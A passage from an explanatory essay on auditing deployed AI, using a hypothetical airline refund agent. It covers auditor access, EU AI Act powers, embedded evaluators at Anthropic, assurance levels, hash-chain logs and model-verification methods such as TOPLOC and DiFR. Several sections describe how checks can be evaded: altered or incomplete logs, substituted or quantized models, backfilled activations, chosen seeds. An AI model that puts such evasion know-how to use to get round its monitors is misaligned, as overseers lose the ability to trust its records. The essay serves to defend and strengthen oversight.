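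On this evidence, an auditor of the refund agent should ask for the training data and permission to run many queries at least as firmly as for the activations.

### Letting auditors in without losing the model

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. A stolen copy of the weights would work without the developer's safeguards. Training methods are valuable trade secrets. Customers' conversations are private, and so are the activations they produce, since it may be possible to work out the text from the activations.

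Keeping the weights on the developer's servers helps, but less than it might seem. Suppose one unit multiplies two incoming activations by two secret weights and adds the results. An auditor sees the activations 1 and 2 produce 8, and then 2 and 1 produce 7:

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 8 \qquad\qquad 2w_1 + w_2 = 7$$

The weights must be 2 and 3. The same algebra works on a whole table of weights. If the table takes in 7,168 numbers, an auditor who recorded the inputs and outputs for 7,168 sufficiently varied tokens could in principle solve for every weight in it. Two conversations like the passenger's contain more text than that. Casper and colleagues warn of this kind of reconstruction, though they think sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk. They suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

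They also discuss several ways to give auditors deep access:

- **Remote analysis.** The auditor develops her tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer's servers then run them on the real ones.
- **On-site work.** The auditor uses the model in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities on a similar principle.
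- **Legal duties.** Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses, and rules against conflicts of interest.

Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers, in which a few people see the confidential material and stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. They also want the test environment to hide the auditor's tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides by using secure areas on graphics chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

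### Who can insist on access?

In the EU, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information needed to show compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts for this, and request access through an API (a connection for other software) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 doesn't mention activations, but that wording seems broad enough to cover them. The article leaves the details to separate implementing rules. A provider that obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

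These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and changed the Commission's position considerably. In May, it was still relying on companies to volunteer access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to access.

On 29 August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security and independent evaluations, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq expects evaluations of models to follow.

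None of this gives the passenger any right to inspect the agent's internals. The powers mostly apply to the company that made the underlying model, and national authorities oversee most other AI systems. The agent's supplier has slightly more leverage, because a business that builds on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the EU's AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act.

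The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further on outside evaluators, but it is voluntary. Under its safety chapter, companies monitoring their riskiest models after release should give independent evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe to ones already assessed are exempt. The access provision doesn't mention activations. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta has not signed.

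### Evaluators who work inside the company

A newer idea is the *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside an AI company for an extended period with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators in September 2026. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included them among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced development.

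Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Under the reported terms, Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

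METR's team isn't allowed to access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. If the refund agent ran on Claude, the team couldn't look up the passenger's conversation. The restriction on architecture might also make some interpretability work awkward, since an attribution graph requires features from every layer.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report.

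Critics have several complaints about the arrangement:

- **Independence.** The companies choose who evaluates them. Anthropic is also paying Accenture to embed evaluators, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.
- **Numbers.** "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.
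- **Control over publication.** Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.
- **False comfort.** Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who fear that Amodei's wider plan would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

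Congressman Ted Lieu argued in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) that access for evaluators will have limited effect if a company can't control its models. That is true, but it is a reason to do more, and six people with access still learn more than none. I think the complaint about independence is the most serious, because an evaluator that a company can replace has a reason to be lenient, however good its access.

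The terms may not stay voluntary for long. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a workshop in January 2027, asks experts for proposals on these questions, including when a provider may redact a report and whether the report should indicate if the redactions affect its conclusions.

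### How much an audit can rule out

A reader of an audit report needs to know how far the auditor could have been fooled. Brundage, who works at the auditing institute AVERI, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Typical access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, token probabilities, written reasoning, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
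| AAL-2, months | Some internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, surprise inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year |

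In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's arrangement at Anthropic doesn't match any single level. Its access to staff and systems resembles AAL-2 or better, but AAL-3 would not allow the company to put the architecture off limits.

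The cost estimates are guesses, as Brundage and colleagues say, and even the lowest is a lot for the supplier of a refund agent. Some of their advice costs nothing, though. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal and say so. Financial auditors already follow a similar rule.

### A log that reveals tampering

Suppose the airline gives the passenger's lawyer a log altered to show that the agent used the 2028 refund policy, when it actually used the 2027 one. A *hash chain* can expose the change. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and in a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash.

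Here is a toy version with three entries. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 31 (starting from zero), adding the number in the entry and dividing by 997.

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | After someone changes 2027 to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the policy page | 2027 | 33 | 34 |
| Refund requested, in dollars | 420 | 446 | 477 |
| Reply code (4 means refused) | 4 | 869 | 833 |

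The change alters every later fingerprint. But the airline controls the log, so it could recalculate the chain and present 833 as the genuine result. The method works only if someone else already has the 869. The airline could send its latest fingerprint to an auditor every hour, or print it at the bottom of the passenger's chat. With the toy function, anyone could produce the same fingerprint from different data by adding 997 to an entry. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make this impractical.

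The fingerprint doesn't reveal the conversation, but someone could easily guess a short entry, such as a refund amount, by trying every possibility. Adding a long random number to the entry before calculating its fingerprint prevents this.

A hash chain can't detect an event the software never logged. If the software hadn't recorded the policy page, the other two entries would give the fingerprints 420 and 63, and the chain would pass every check. The chain also can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or changes made before anyone outside received the fingerprint.

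The best protection against missing entries is a second record that the same people don't control. If the policy database logs every page it sends out, an auditor can compare the two logs and find pages that were sent out but have no matching entry. Brundage and colleagues suggest using random sampling and protected whistleblower channels to detect information that a company has withheld.

### Did the declared model write this reply?

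Even an unaltered log may list the wrong model. A supplier could have an auditor test a large, expensive model and then serve customers a cheaper one, or a *quantized* copy with weights rounded to save memory. An auditor with the declared weights can replay the conversation and compare the results, but they will differ slightly in their last digits even if the supplier used the declared model. An ordinary hash of the activations can't confirm a match, because even a tiny difference in the activations produces a completely different hash.

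TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect published in January 2025, uses a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. While generating a reply, the supplier encodes the positions and values of the 128 largest activations from the last layer in a formula. The auditor replays the text and checks whether the activations she gets are close to those the formula gives. The formula takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for saving all of that layer's activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The passenger's 5,000-token conversation would need about 40 KB.

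In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt and numerical precision, with no false alarms. However, a method that raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs could still have a false alarm rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 30 false alarms a day for an airline with 10,000 conversations a day.

The supplier could also get around this kind of check by having a cheap model write the reply and then running the declared model over the finished text to produce genuine activations. To catch this, the auditor has to test whether the declared model would have produced those words.

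*DiFR: Inference Verification Despite Nondeterminism* (2025) uses the random seed to do this. Suppose the declared model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.55 and "refund" 0.45, and the software refuses whenever its random number is below 0.55. If the recorded seed produces 0.30, the agent should refuse. A rounding difference that moved the threshold to 0.549 would not change the result. If a substitute model gave "refuse" a probability of only 0.25, the same random number would produce a refund, and the auditor would notice the mismatch. A run of the declared model fails the check only when the random number falls very close to the threshold.

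This version, Token-DiFR, needs no storage beyond the tokens and the seed. Within 300 tokens of output, it distinguished a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The passenger's reply might be only 60 tokens long, so an auditor would have to combine several conversations. A second version, Activation-DiFR, also saves compressed activations and needs only two tokens to do equally well. It uses 25–75% less data than earlier methods.

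The supplier must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the message, or it could try seeds until one gave the answer it wanted. The auditor also needs to know that the text she replays is what the passenger wrote, which she can check using the hash chain and the passenger's own copy.

### Checking without the weights

TOPLOC and DiFR both require someone trustworthy to run the declared model, and a supplier may not want to give its weights to anybody. A *zero-knowledge proof* could in principle avoid this. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint produced a particular output from a particular input. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights.

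Such proofs take a lot of computation. In 2024, the system zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, which a graphics chip can do in under a second, though the proof was less than 200 KB. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has over 100 times as many parameters, although it uses only some of them for each token. At zkLLM's speed, proofs might be practical for one disputed refusal on a small model, but not for 10,000 conversations a day. They also tend to use whole-number arithmetic, so the proof may cover a slightly rounded version of the model the supplier serves.

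Secure hardware is faster. The chip signs a statement identifying the software and weights it ran, and the auditor checks the signature. She has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the chip, which is why AAL-4 includes disassembling samples of the hardware.
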